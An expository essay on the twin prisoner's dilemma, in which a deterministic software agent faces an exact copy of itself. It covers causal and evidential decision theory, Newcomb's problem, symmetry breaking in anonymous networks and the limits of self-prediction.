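# Predicting an Exact Copy: When Knowing a Clone's Decision Procedure Tells You What It Will Do

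## The clone problem and the terms it needs

The clone problem belongs to decision theory and game theory. An agent must choose an action while an exact copy of it, running the same decision procedure, faces the same choice somewhere else. The agent knows this but cannot communicate with the copy or affect what it does. Philosophers have argued about cases of this kind since the 1960s, mostly because an action in them can be evidence for something it does not cause.

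The usual setting is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most writers credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

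In the clone version, the player is a deterministic software agent that wants money for itself and doesn't care about its copies. An operator copies the agent, places the original and the copy in identical simulated rooms, and lets each either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. The rooms are so far apart that no signal could pass between them before both have chosen.

| | Copy sends | Copy takes |
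|---|---|---|
| **Agent sends** | Agent $1,000,000; copy $1,000,000 | Agent $0; copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent takes** | Agent $1,001,000; copy $0 | Agent $1,000; copy $1,000 |

Game theorists call the generous move "cooperate" (C) and the selfish one "defect" (D). T, the temptation, is the payoff to a player who defects against a cooperator. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker" payoff to a player who cooperates alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Here T is $1,001,000, R is $1,000,000, P is $1,000 and S is $0. Defecting pays more against either move, because T > R and P > S, so D strictly dominates C. But two defectors each get less than two cooperators would, because R > P.

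With these figures, the agent wins a million if the copy sends, plus a thousand if the agent takes, so the agent's own button controls only the thousand.

A one-shot game of this sort against a copy of oneself is called the twin prisoner's dilemma. "Twin" refers to the copy, not to a biological twin, though psychologists have also run the game with biological twins and found them more likely to cooperate than strangers.

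### Procedures, inputs and copies

A decision procedure is the rule or program that turns an agent's inputs into an action. With *f* for the procedure, *x* for the input and *a* for the action,

*a* = *f*(*x*).

The input *x* is everything the procedure's result can depend on, including what the agent perceives, its memory, any labels it can read, the time on its clock and any random bits it draws. The definition is this broad because a difference in any of these can make two copies act differently. Suppose a program sends the money if the number on the door is even and takes it if the number is odd. Two agents running this program behind doors 4 and 7 will act differently, but only because their inputs differ.

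A procedure is deterministic if it gives one and the same action whenever the starting state and the inputs are the same. An exact copy, or clone, is a second agent with the same decision procedure and the same starting state. Nothing in that definition covers what happens to the copy afterwards: a perfect clone can wake up behind a different door. So the twin prisoner's dilemma needs a further stipulation. If the original's action is *a*₁ = *f*(*x*₁) and the copy's is *a*₂ = *f*(*x*₂), the identical rooms are there to make *x*₁ = *x*₂. (Copies that flip coins fit the same notation, with the result of the flip as part of *x*.)

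A copy need not be made of the same stuff as the original. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis counted an atom-for-atom duplicate, a working scale model, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus as possible replicas of a person. On his account, a replica has the most predictive power when it matches the original perfectly in the respects relevant to the decision, and other resemblances do not matter. He also allowed for poorer replicas, which agree with the original only some of the time. A near copy is an agent whose procedure, state or inputs differ slightly from one's own.

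### Matching and prediction

Someone facing a clone might want to know whether it will do the same thing they do. They might also want to know, before choosing, what that will be. These two questions are easy to confuse, and most of what is puzzling about clones comes from confusing them.

Matching means that two agents take the same action, whatever it is (*a*₁ = *a*₂). Prediction means knowing which action an agent will take, such as *a*₂ = C. An agent can be certain that *a*₁ = *a*₂ without knowing what either action is.

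Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, imagined a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who are each asked to divide 507 by 13. Before she starts, the girl guesses that the answer is 49, or maybe 39. She can already be sure that if they both work it out correctly, their answers will match, even if they never communicate. But she doesn't yet know what either of them will write. To find out, she has to do the division, which gives her own answer as well as his.

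Discussions of the twin case often use a shorter comparison. In *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heighn likens the players to two calculators that both show 4 for 2 + 2. Neither causally influences the other, yet anyone who sees one result knows the other. The comparison correctly illustrates matching, but everybody already knows what 2 + 2 is, so it obscures the difference between knowing that the calculators will agree and knowing what they will show. The difference is clearer with 507 and 13, where most people don't already know the answer.

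Matching rules out the two cells of the payoff table in which the players act differently. The agent will get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, but matching alone does not determine which. If the agent were certain of matching and could also predict the copy's move, only one cell would remain.

A player can also predict another's move without matching it. Anyone who reads a one-line program that always takes the money can predict its move, even if they then choose to send. An operator with a spare copy of the program and a record of its inputs could predict a deterministic clone's action by running the copy ahead of time. The agent has a harder task, because it would have to find its clone's action using the same procedure whose result it wants to know. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, made a related remark in passing, that players who know each other's game algorithms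 cannot necessarily forecast each other's strategies.

### Two decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. When comparing acts, a causal decision theorist holds fixed the probability of anything the acts cannot influence, even if performing one would be evidence about it.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things are. Ahmed, who defends this view in *Evidential Decision Theory*, puts it as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." An evidential decision theorist weighs outcomes by their probability given the act, whether or not the act would cause them.

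The causal and evidential views assign different values to the agent's options in the clone case. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the copy sends the million. The agent cannot influence the copy, so on the causal view sending is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking is worth $1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000. Taking is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. On the evidential view, the probability that the copy sends is 1 if the agent sends and 0 if the agent takes, so sending is worth $1,000,000 and taking is worth $1,000. The agent can make either comparison without predicting what the copy will do, because *q* cancels out of the causal one and the evidential one uses only the certainty that the two choices match.

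Newcomb's problem is the best-known case in which the theories disagree. Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes an agent who can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone, but agents who take only the opaque box are very likely to find the million.

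Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb's problems, one for each prisoner. In Lewis's version, two human prisoners face the same dollar figures as the software agent and its copy. Each can take a visible thousand, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Lewis turned Newcomb's problem into this one by removing the parts that make no difference to the choice. The prediction need not come first, as long as the agent cannot affect it, and nobody even has to make one. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome *could* warrant a prediction. The most straightforward such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of the predicament and see what it does. A fellow prisoner who thinks in much the same way serves as that replica. Lewis therefore uses "predictive" more loosely than "prediction" is used above, because the copy's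 act counts as predictive of the agent's even if nobody learns of it until both have chosen.

The prisoners do not have to be very alike for the two theories to disagree. Let *A* be the agent's probability that the other will take the thousand given that the agent takes it, and *B* the probability that the other will decline given that the agent declines. Let *r* be the value of the thousand as a fraction of the value of the million, which is 0.001 if value is proportional to money. Counting in millions, declining has an evidential value of *B* and taking has (1 − *A*) + *r*. Declining therefore has the higher evidential value whenever *A* + *B* > 1 + *r*. When *r* is 0.001, the average of *A* and *B* only has to exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. Not everyone accepts that the puzzles are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Hurley and Bermúdez as philosophers who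 find significant differences between them.

### Where the case came from

The argument that like players must act alike is older than the clone problem. Howard traces it to Anatol Rapoport, who raised it in *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966) but did not press it. Lewis credits Nozick's 1969 paper with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. In *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma* (1975), Steven Brams described the prisoner's dilemma as a "symmetricized" form of Newcomb's problem.

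Lawrence Davis gave the argument from symmetry its first sustained defence in 1977 and returned to it in 1985. *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995) reports that Davis tried to show that, under certain conditions, it is rational to cooperate even in a single play. Davis's players are alike because both are rational. Lewis pointed out in 1979 that players might also be alike because both are prone to the same irrationality, which suggests that the argument depends on the players' likeness and does not require them to be rational. Lewis still held that a player should defect, which in his version means taking a thousand dollars, however certain the player is that the other will decide the same way.

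Hofstadter brought the idea to a wide readership in the June 1983 issue of *Scientific American*. He had written to twenty friends, inviting each to send in a single C (cooperate) or D (defect) that would count as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would earn $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would earn $5 and the cooperator nothing. Hofstadter thought that people who reason correctly must reach the same answer, should realise this, and should therefore ask only whether they prefer everyone to play C, worth $57 to each, or everyone to play D, worth $19. He called players who reason this way, and rely on one another to do so, "superrational". He expected most of his friends to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

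The result is weak evidence about clones, because twenty clever people who read the same letter are not running the same procedure. It does show how strong the clone case's assumption of identical procedures is. One of the twenty, Scott Buresh, tried something like self-simulation. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed the others were like him, and forecast six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then worked out that defecting against such a group would give him a higher payoff, and defected, so making the forecast led him to abandon the inclination he had based it on.

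In 1988 Howard proposed a tournament in which the players are computer programs instead of people. Each program receives its opponent's program as data, and Howard does not assume that any of them is rational. Anyone can then check whether two players are alike by comparing their programs line by line, without having to judge whether two minds are alike.

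## Why the same procedure and the same inputs give the same action

Two exact copies that receive the same inputs must take the same actions. A short proof by induction shows this, and the proof holds even if no one can predict what those actions will be.

### The proof

The formula *a* = *f*(*x*) treats a decision as a single jump from input to action. A real program gets there in steps and may take in new information along the way. To follow the steps, it helps to split the input *x* into what the agent already holds at the start, such as its memory, and what reaches it later. Let *s*ₜ be the agent's complete internal state at step *t*, including its place in the program, and let *x*ₜ be whatever reaches it from outside at that step. In a deterministic agent, these two things fix the next state:

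*s*ₜ₊₁ = *g*(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ).

Here *g* is the part of the decision procedure that updates the state. At each step the procedure also checks the state to determine whether to act and, if so, which action to take.

For the proof, we assume that the original and the copy start in the same state and receive the same input at every step.

1. At step 0 the two states are equal, because that is part of what it means to be an exact copy.
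2. Suppose the states are equal at some step *t*. The inputs at that step are equal too, so *g* works on the same pair in both rooms. A function has only one value for a given pair, so the states at step *t* + 1 are also equal.
3. Equality therefore passes from step 0 to step 1, from step 1 to step 2, and so on through every later step.
4. Whether to act, and how, depends only on the state. So the two agents act at the same step and take the same action.

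If the procedure never reaches a decision, neither agent ever acts.

A small program illustrates the proof. It starts with a total of 2 and adds each number that appears on a screen. After three numbers, it sends the million if the total is even and takes the thousand if the total is odd. If the original and the copy both see 5, 1 and 4, both totals run 7, 8, 12, and both agents send. We can tell that the totals will match without doing the addition. But if the copy's screen shows 2 where the original's shows 1, the copy's total runs 7, 9, 13 and the copy takes. Both agents still run the same program, but their inputs differ at the second number, so the proof no longer applies from that step on.

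The argument holds even if *g* is a bad procedure. A procedure full of errors makes the same errors at the same steps in both rooms, so two clones can be confident that their actions will match even if they don't trust their own reasoning.

### What has to count as input

Equal inputs are harder to arrange than equal starting states. For the proof to hold, *x*ₜ has to contain everything outside the stored state that could change the next state. Labels, clock times and random bits belong there, as before, but some items are easier to overlook:

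- Tiny details of the room. A scratch on one desk counts if the camera can pick it up.
- The order in which signals arrive. A program that acts on whichever of two messages comes first may act differently from its copy, even though both receive the same two messages.
- Messages from other agents, including the copy.
- Hardware faults. A stray flipped bit changes the state without going through the program at all, so the proof has to either exclude such faults or treat them as inputs.

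Some inputs also depend on what the agent has just done. An agent that picks up a marker sees the marker move, and what it sees affects its next state. The same induction covers this case if we treat the agent and its room as one system whose state is the pair (*s*ₜ, *r*ₜ), where *r*ₜ is the state of the room. If the agents and rooms start out identical and change by the same deterministic rules, the pairs stay equal, and so do the inputs that each room supplies to its agent. An operator who starts two sealed simulations from the same state and doesn't interfere with them therefore doesn't need to check at every step that the rooms still match.

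Giving two copies the same inputs is easy with software and close to impossible with people. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, pointed out that trivial stimuli may sway a person who tries to choose at random, so a faithful replica would need surroundings copied in immense detail.

The proof covers the agents' actions but not their consequences. Both agents press the same button, but whether the two presses have the same effect depends on the wiring behind the buttons, which the agents may know nothing about. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the wiring is the same on both sides, so either both agents send or both take. With more copies, the proof rules out far more combinations of actions. Ten agents with two options each could act in 1,024 different combinations, but ten exact copies with equal inputs can produce only two of them.

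### Trying to differ from a copy

Suppose each simulated room contains a whiteboard. Whatever the agent writes on its board will also be on the copy's board, however far apart the rooms are. The same is true of other actions, so if the agent dances, the copy does the same dance.

Suppose the operator offers each agent ten million dollars if the two boards differ. The agent is about to write "up" when it realises that its copy must be about to do the same, so it switches to "down". The copy has the same thought at the same moment and also switches. The agent may then decide to write whatever comes to mind, or to change its mind many times before writing. None of this can work, because the copy goes through the same states, and the induction covers every sequence of states that the procedure can produce.

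Leslie's article is mostly about whether it is reasonable to say that the agent controls the copy's hand. Leslie imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a giant mirror, except that a hand pressed against it meets flesh. The universe turns out to be symmetric and deterministic, with a double on the other side who mirrors Leslie's every move. If Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, the double kills a bird too.

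Leslie does not think that this is causation. If a snake creeps up on the double, another must be creeping up on Leslie, and each of them runs because of the nearer snake. The two runs have a common explanation, just as lamb might fetch the same price at two auctions because supply and demand were the same at both. But Leslie also thinks that throwing the stone not only provides evidence about the double but *ensures* that the second bird dies, in the sense that if Leslie were to throw, the double would too. Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causing" and considers it just as good as causation for getting things done. Unlike causation, it runs both ways, so Leslie and the double quasi-cause each other's throws.

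The induction supports part of this by showing that, in every run with equal starting states and equal inputs, either both agents throw or neither does. It does not show that the agent has power over its copy, because a guarantee that two things go together is not in itself a reason to treat one as a means to the other. Most of the argument about the twin prisoner's dilemma is over whether the step from that guarantee to treating one as a means to the other is legitimate.

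### From matching to cooperating

The case for cooperating with a clone usually takes this form:

1. The agent and its copy will act alike.
2. So either both will send or both will take.
3. The agent gets $1,000,000 if both send and $1,000 if both take.
4. So the agent should send.

The induction proves line 1, line 2 follows from line 1, and line 3 comes from the payoff table. Someone can accept all three and still reject line 4. Davis defended the step to line 4, and Hofstadter's superrational players take the same step when they ask only which matching outcome they prefer.

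The game theorist Ken Binmore thinks the step is a mistake. In his review of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore calls the argument the "Symmetry Fallacy" and credits it to Rapoport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers readers to two chapters of Binmore's 1994 book *Playing Fair* for a full rebuttal.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, quote an objection from Binmore in the 1980s. Binmore wrote that a player must be able to cope with the possibility that its opponents reason differently. Otherwise it resembles a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that the play was correct and would have won if the opponents had also played correctly. On this view, a rational player must be able to take advantage of other people's bad play.

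This seems right about players who expect to match because they assume that everyone is rational. Hofstadter's twenty friends were in that position, and the six who cooperated did badly. It applies much less to a clone, because the agent knows that an operator copied it and doesn't have to assume anything about how well either of them reasons. The agent also can't exploit the copy's mistakes, because it makes the same ones.

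Another difficulty with line 4 comes from a comparison that supporters of the argument like to use. Howard's statement of the argument, which Barasz and colleagues reproduce, likens the players to two good students who must get the same answer because they are doing the same sum. The students match because the sum has only one right answer, which neither of them can choose. If the question "what should I do here?" also has one right answer, two rational players will match by finding it, even if the right answer is to defect. So the comparison explains why rational players would choose the same action, but it gives them no reason to cooperate.

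A defender of cooperation can reply that clones act alike because they run the same procedure on the same inputs, whether or not the resulting action is rational. The agent can therefore rely on the match before it knows which action is rational. Its deliberation determines what the procedure does in this situation, and the copy is going through the same deliberation in the other room. This answers the worry about the students, but it leaves open whether the agent, in deciding, should treat the copy's action as depending on its decision.

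#### Holding the copy's action fixed

Causal decision theorists think it should not. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show how causal reasoning handles two identical deterministic agents, but they disagree with its conclusion.

Causal theorists use a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node stands for the agent's action, another for the opponent's action, and a third for the agent's payoff. Arrows run from both actions to the payoff, but no arrow connects the two actions. To work out what would happen if the agent defected, the causal theorist cuts the agent's action off from whatever normally produces it, sets it to "defect", and follows the arrows forward. This leaves the opponent's node unchanged, so the probability that the opponent cooperates is the same whichever act the agent considers. That probability cancels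 out, as *q* did in the dollar version, and defecting has the higher expected payoff.

Soares and Fallenstein list Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce among the philosophers who accept this result even for perfect copies. They contrast these philosophers with Bar-Hillel and Margalit, who argued in 1972 that identical agents should cooperate because their actions must match.

A thought experiment makes the causal position more attractive than the algebra does. Imagine that a friend of the agent can see into the copy's room and wants the agent to end up with as much money as possible. If the friend sees the copy sending, the friend will want the agent to take, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. If the friend sees the copy taking, the friend will still want the agent to take, since $1,000 is more than nothing. The agent knows this without asking, and it seems odd to act against the wishes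 of a better-informed friend who shares one's goals. The defender of cooperation can reply that anyone who sees the copy sending, and knows about the match, also knows that the agent is about to send, so the friend is wishing for something that the set-up rules out.

#### Two ways to imagine the other choice

Both sides accept that if the agent sends, the copy sends. They disagree about what *would* happen if the agent acted differently than it actually does.

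In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis draws a similar distinction for Newcomb's problem. He says that people who take only the opaque box are persuaded by plain "if" statements, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire". People who take both boxes think they have no choice between taking the million and leaving it, because the money is either in the box or it isn't.

Suppose that in the clone case, the agent and its copy both take the thousand. What would have happened if the agent had sent instead? Since the agent is deterministic, something else would have had to be different too. If we change only the agent's own last step, the copy still takes, and the agent gets nothing. If we change the program or the starting state that the two share, the copy sends as well, and the agent gets a million.

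Causal theorists imagine the change in the first way, and defenders of cooperation imagine it in the second. The induction doesn't show which is right, because it applies to agents with the same procedure, starting state and inputs, and the first way deliberately drops one of those conditions. A causal theorist can therefore accept the whole proof and still hold the copy's action fixed.

Soares and Fallenstein object that this ignores something the agent knows. The two actions have no causal connection, but they are logically connected, so one agent cannot cooperate while the other defects. Suppose the agent starts out 99% sure that the copy will take the thousand. On the causal calculation, sending is worth $10,000 and taking is worth $11,000. But an agent that is certain the copy will do the same as it does should expect $1,000,000 if it sends.

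The causal theorist's best reply is probably that these figures are meant for comparing the acts, not as forecasts, and that the comparison isolates the $1,000 that the agent's own button controls. This reply is coherent, but it means the causal theorist has to tell the agent to choose by numbers it doesn't expect to see. Many people find this hard to accept when so much money is at stake.

Leslie attacks the dominance argument by replacing the replica with an actor who watches the player and copies each move, with a small chance of error. The payoff table still has four cells, and defecting still looks better in each column. Yet nobody would defect, because the player's move causes the actor's. So a payoff table alone can't show that defecting is best. The argument also needs the two choices to be independent, and Leslie's example doesn't show what kind of independence is required. Causal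 theorists think causal independence is enough, which would explain why the replica and the actor call for different treatment. Leslie thinks any connection strong enough to guarantee the result, causal or not, defeats the argument.

The dispute only concerns the agent's own choice, made after the copying, when the two agents still match but neither can affect the other. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if someone can rewrite one agent after the copying, causal reasoning correctly implies that they should make it defect, because the copy would stay as it was and the two would no longer be running the same procedure. A programmer who writes the agent before the copying should make it cooperate. A causal theorist can agree with that too, because the programmer's work then causes both agents' actions.

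According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, logicians and game theorists have since formalized both arguments, which exposes hidden assumptions about rationality, but each view still has committed supporters.

### When copies win by differing

Matching helps players who hope to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but it is easy to design games in which it hurts them. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, an online post, uses two games with pennies. In both, each player chooses heads or tails without communicating. In the matching game, each player gets one point if they choose the same side, and in the differing game, each gets one point if they choose different sides.

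| Choices | Matching game | Differing game |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1 point each | 0 points each |
| Both tails | 1 point each | 0 points each |
| One heads, one tails | 0 points each | 1 point each |

Two strangers who choose at random will average half a point in either game. Exact copies with equal inputs can only reach the first two rows. They always win the matching game, even if they pick heads for no better reason than that it comes first in the alphabet. They always lose the differing game, whatever they do. (Tossing a coin only helps them if the two tosses can come out differently.)

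This is puzzling because the two games are the same by the usual standards of game theory. In the matching game, the winning pairs are heads–heads and tails–tails. If we swap the names of the second player's options, so that "heads" becomes "tails" and vice versa, the winning pairs become heads–tails and tails–heads, which are the winning pairs of the differing game. Game theorists normally assume that nothing important depends on what the options are called, so anyone who can solve one game should be able to solve the other.

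The post concludes that superrational reasoning, and any theory built on it, must treat options differently depending on their names. It also argues that no better theory of rationality could fix this, because copies will keep winning one game and losing the other however well they reason.

For copies, "the same action" means the same physical output of the same program. Suppose each room has a left button and a right button. The induction guarantees that both copies press the same button, say the left one. An operator who wants them to win the differing game could secretly swap the wires behind the second copy's buttons, so that a left press registers as heads for one copy and as tails for the other. The copies would then win every time without either noticing. But if the operator swaps visible labels on the second copy's buttons, the inputs are no longer equal, and the guarantee no longer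 applies. Swapping one player's names changes which outcomes count as the same, which is harmless on paper because the paper game doesn't include buttons.

In the prisoner's dilemma too, the argument for cooperating with a clone depends both on the agents being alike and on their buttons having the same effects. If the second copy's wires were swapped and both copies pressed "send", one would send and the other would take.

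One reader of the post, who had a background in distributed computing, objected that there was no paradox. Researchers in that field study systems of many processors that run the same program. They have long distinguished *agreement*, where the processors must all settle on the same value, from *symmetry breaking*, where processors that start out alike must end up doing different things. The matching game is an agreement problem and the differing game is a symmetry-breaking problem, and there is no reason to expect a method for one to work for the other. The post's author replied that the result was surprising to game theorists, because classical game theory treats the two games as equivalent and superrationality doesn't.

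The two positions don't really conflict, because the games are equivalent when each player can choose independently but not when the players must run the same program on the same inputs. The post gives good reason to doubt that reasoning about copies will yield a tidier game theory than the ordinary kind. Its argument is consistent with the guarantee that copies given the same inputs will act the same way, and uses that guarantee twice.

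### Copies that can exchange messages

The same discussion covered whether it would help the copies to talk to each other. The post's author thought not, because an agent could ask itself what it would say to its copy and so know what the copy was about to say. The reader replied that identical processors often do break symmetry by communicating, as long as something else about the system is uneven.

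The computer scientist Dana Angluin had worked out much of this in 1980 while studying leader election, in which a group of connected processors must make exactly one of them the leader. With two processors, this problem is equivalent to the differing game. If they can elect a leader, the leader can choose heads and the other can choose tails. If they can reliably choose different sides, the one that chooses heads can become the leader.

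Angluin showed that identical deterministic processors in a ring cannot elect a single leader. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a version of the proof. The processors have no names or numbers to tell them apart, they all start in the same state, and they work in rounds. In each round, every processor sends messages to its neighbours, receives messages from them, and computes its next state. If all the processors start a round in the same state, they send and receive the same messages, so they compute the same next state. By induction, they are in the same state after every round. If one of them declares itself the leader, all the others do so in the same round.

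This argument is the clone proof with messages added. In the sealed rooms, the inputs stayed equal because nothing came in from outside. In the ring, the processors do receive messages, but they all receive the same ones because the senders are in the same state. The same is true of two clones connected by telephone. If one says "I'll take heads, you take tails", it hears the other say the same thing at the same moment, and however long they negotiate, they will never arrive at different choices.

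*Leader Election* notes that the result still holds if the designer knows how many processors there are and each processor can tell its clockwise neighbour from its anticlockwise one. It also holds in other symmetric networks, such as those where every processor is linked to every other. Angluin's own treatment went beyond rings and, according to *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks*, used coverings, an idea from topological graph theory. Roughly, a covering maps a larger network onto a smaller one so that each processor's links look the same in both. Processors that map to the same point of the smaller network can go on behaving identically forever, so none of them is guaranteed to become the only leader.

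The version with rounds assumes that all the processors move in step, but processors in real networks often don't. Timing counts as an input, so uneven timing may sometimes make the copies act differently, but it isn't guaranteed to. Fokkink's *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks* considers a ring in which messages can take any amount of time to arrive. After one processor takes a step, the others can all take the corresponding step, and the ring is then symmetric again. Since messages could always arrive in an order that allows this, no program can guarantee that the ring will elect a leader and stop.

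In an uneven network, processors running the same program can act differently because of where they are. Aspnes gives the example of processors connected in a line instead of a ring. If each processor can tell left from right, it can work out its distance from the left-hand end, which is different for every processor. If they can't, the line looks the same when flipped over, and each processor is paired with the one at the same distance from the opposite end. In a line of three, the two end processors will always do the same thing. The middle one has two neighbours where the others have one, so the same program can make it the leader.

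## Why an agent cannot always work out its clone's action before choosing

An agent could try to predict its clone by running the clone's procedure on the clone's inputs. Suppose the agent can read its own source code and has a complete record of its room. The clone's code and room are the same, so the agent seems to have all the information it needs. It plans to simulate the clone, see whether the clone sends the million or takes the thousand, and then choose.

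An agent may try to predict its clone's action by simulating the clone. Because the clone runs the same procedure, the simulated clone also simulates the agent, and that simulated agent simulates its own clone in turn. Each simulation needs the result of the one inside it before it can finish. If the procedure always begins this way, no simulation ever returns a result, and neither agent ever acts. Some programs avoid this regress by reasoning about the code without running it, but an agent that relies only on full simulation cannot.

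### Why a faster computer doesn't help

Suppose the agent's decision procedure takes *N* steps on its inputs. If it includes a complete step-by-step simulation of itself on the same inputs, that simulation takes at least *N* steps. The agent then needs at least one more step to read the result and act on it. So *N* would have to be at least *N* + 1, which is impossible for any finite number. A faster processor doesn't help, because it speeds up the simulation and the rest of the procedure equally.

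*Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) makes a similar point about memory. Suppose a computer could predict its own complete state at twice the speed of real time. After 5 seconds it would have worked out its state at 10 seconds. That state includes the contents of its memory, which by then will hold a prediction of its state at 20 seconds. So the computer would already have that prediction too, along with its states at 40 seconds, 80 seconds and so on. Its finite memory would have to contain its whole future, which is possible only if the computer is idle and its state never changes.

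Both arguments rule out complete simulations, but the agent only needs to know which button its clone will press, and there may be a shortcut to that. For example, if a procedure counts to a million and then takes the thousand regardless, anyone who reads its last line can predict its action without counting.

No shortcut works for every procedure, however. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, shows this by adapting a 1965 theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. The proof concerns all programs that answer yes or no to a question within some time limit, where silence counts as a no. If a general predictor could work out any such program's answer to any question within the same limit, we could use it to build a contrary program. This program would receive another program's description, use the predictor to find out how that program would answer if given its own description,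 and then give the opposite answer. Flipping an answer takes almost no time, so Lloyd treats the contrary program as finishing within the limit too. When the contrary program is given its own description, it answers the opposite of what the predictor says it will answer. The predictor is therefore wrong, so any general method must sometimes take longer than the program it is predicting.

Alan Turing used the same kind of construction to prove that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Lloyd uses Turing's result for agents with no time limit.

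Lloyd concludes that deciders can't know their decisions in advance without, in effect, simulating the whole decision process. This goes further than the proof, which shows that every general method fails somewhere but doesn't rule out predicting a particular agent quickly. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, come closer to supporting Lloyd's conclusion. They conjecture that a computer able to reproduce the output of any program must, for most programs, go through something like a step-by-step simulation, but they could not settle the conjecture. So an agent may have a quicker way to work out its own action, but it can't count on having one.

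### The paradox of predictability

Even an agent with enough computing power can fail to predict an outcome if its prediction changes that outcome. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of predictability.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of predictor. An external predictor stands outside the universe and knows its laws and initial state. If the universe is deterministic, this predictor can work out everything that will happen in it. An embedded predictor is part of the universe, so its predictions can affect what happens there.

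In their example, an embedded predictor has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to indicate how someone will vote in a referendum. The voter sees the slip before voting and always does the opposite. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the vote. The prediction is correct only if *P* = *A*, but the voter makes sure that *A* = not-*P*. A correct prediction would therefore need

*P* = not-*P*,

which has no solution. Rummens and Cuypers let the predictor have as much information and computing power as it likes, and it still fails. Nothing here depends on the voter being human, since a simple circuit could do the same job.

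An external predictor does not have this difficulty. It might see that the embedded predictor will give up and write 0 by default, and conclude that the vote will be 1. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. The initial state of the universe already fixes both *P* and *A*. The external predictor has a separate prediction, *P*\*, which it can set equal to *A*. The embedded predictor needs *P* to equal *A* but cannot set *P* independently, so whether they match depends on how the universe happens to run.

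Even the embedded predictor can know how the vote will go, if it knows that it is about to write 0. Rummens (2022) notes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that the predictor can store the right answer in its memory. But it can't reveal that answer without making it wrong.

More generally, the action may depend on the prediction in some other way. If *f* gives the action for each possible prediction, with everything else held fixed, then a correct prediction must satisfy

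*P* = *f*(*P*).

Rummens and Cuypers also describe a fatalist who always takes the action written on the slip, so *f*(*P*) = *P* and every prediction comes true. They regard this as an exception and expect most equations of this kind to have no solution. That seems too pessimistic, because with two options an action can depend on a prediction in only four ways, and three of them allow a correct prediction.

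| How the agent responds to the prediction | Predictions that would be correct |
|---|---|
| Sends, whatever the prediction | "Send" |
| Takes, whatever the prediction | "Take" |
| Does what the prediction says | "Send" and "take" |
| Does the opposite | None |

With *n* options, the share of possible responses that rule out a correct prediction is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ. This is 25% for two options and never rises above about 37%. (Real agents don't choose their responses at random, of course, so these figures don't measure how often prediction fails in practice.)

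Suppose an agent predicts that its clone will do *P* and responds by doing *f*(*P*). The clone must do the same, so the prediction is correct only if *P* = *f*(*P*). In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent that follows causal decision theory takes regardless of its prediction, so it can correctly predict that its clone will take. If the agent's rule is instead to treat the clone as it expects the clone to treat it, either prediction would come true, and the equation doesn't determine which one to make. In the differing game, where copies win only by choosing different sides of a penny, the agent wants to do the opposite of whatever it predicts, so no prediction it acts on can be correct.

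### Scriven's version

In the referendum example, the voter has to see the prediction. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) had already described the version that fits clones, in which the predictor keeps the prediction secret and the other party works it out independently.

Scriven imagines a predictor trying to infer, from some body of information, which of two or more options a chooser will pick. There are three conditions:

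1. The chooser is rational, is able to pick any of the options, and must pick one.
2. The chooser cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option it gets. Scriven calls such a chooser "contrapredictive".
3. The chooser knows what information the predictor is using, and has time to work out everything that this information implies about its own choice.

Suppose the left button pays $10, the right button pays $12, and pressing the button the predictor didn't predict earns a $5 bonus. The bonus is larger than the $2 difference between the buttons, so the agent always earns more by pressing the button that wasn't predicted.

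Suppose the information correctly implies that the chooser will press left. The predictor is rational, so it predicts left. The chooser can infer this prediction from the same information, so it presses right, which contradicts the assumption that it would press left. The same argument works for the right button. Scriven concludes that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all.

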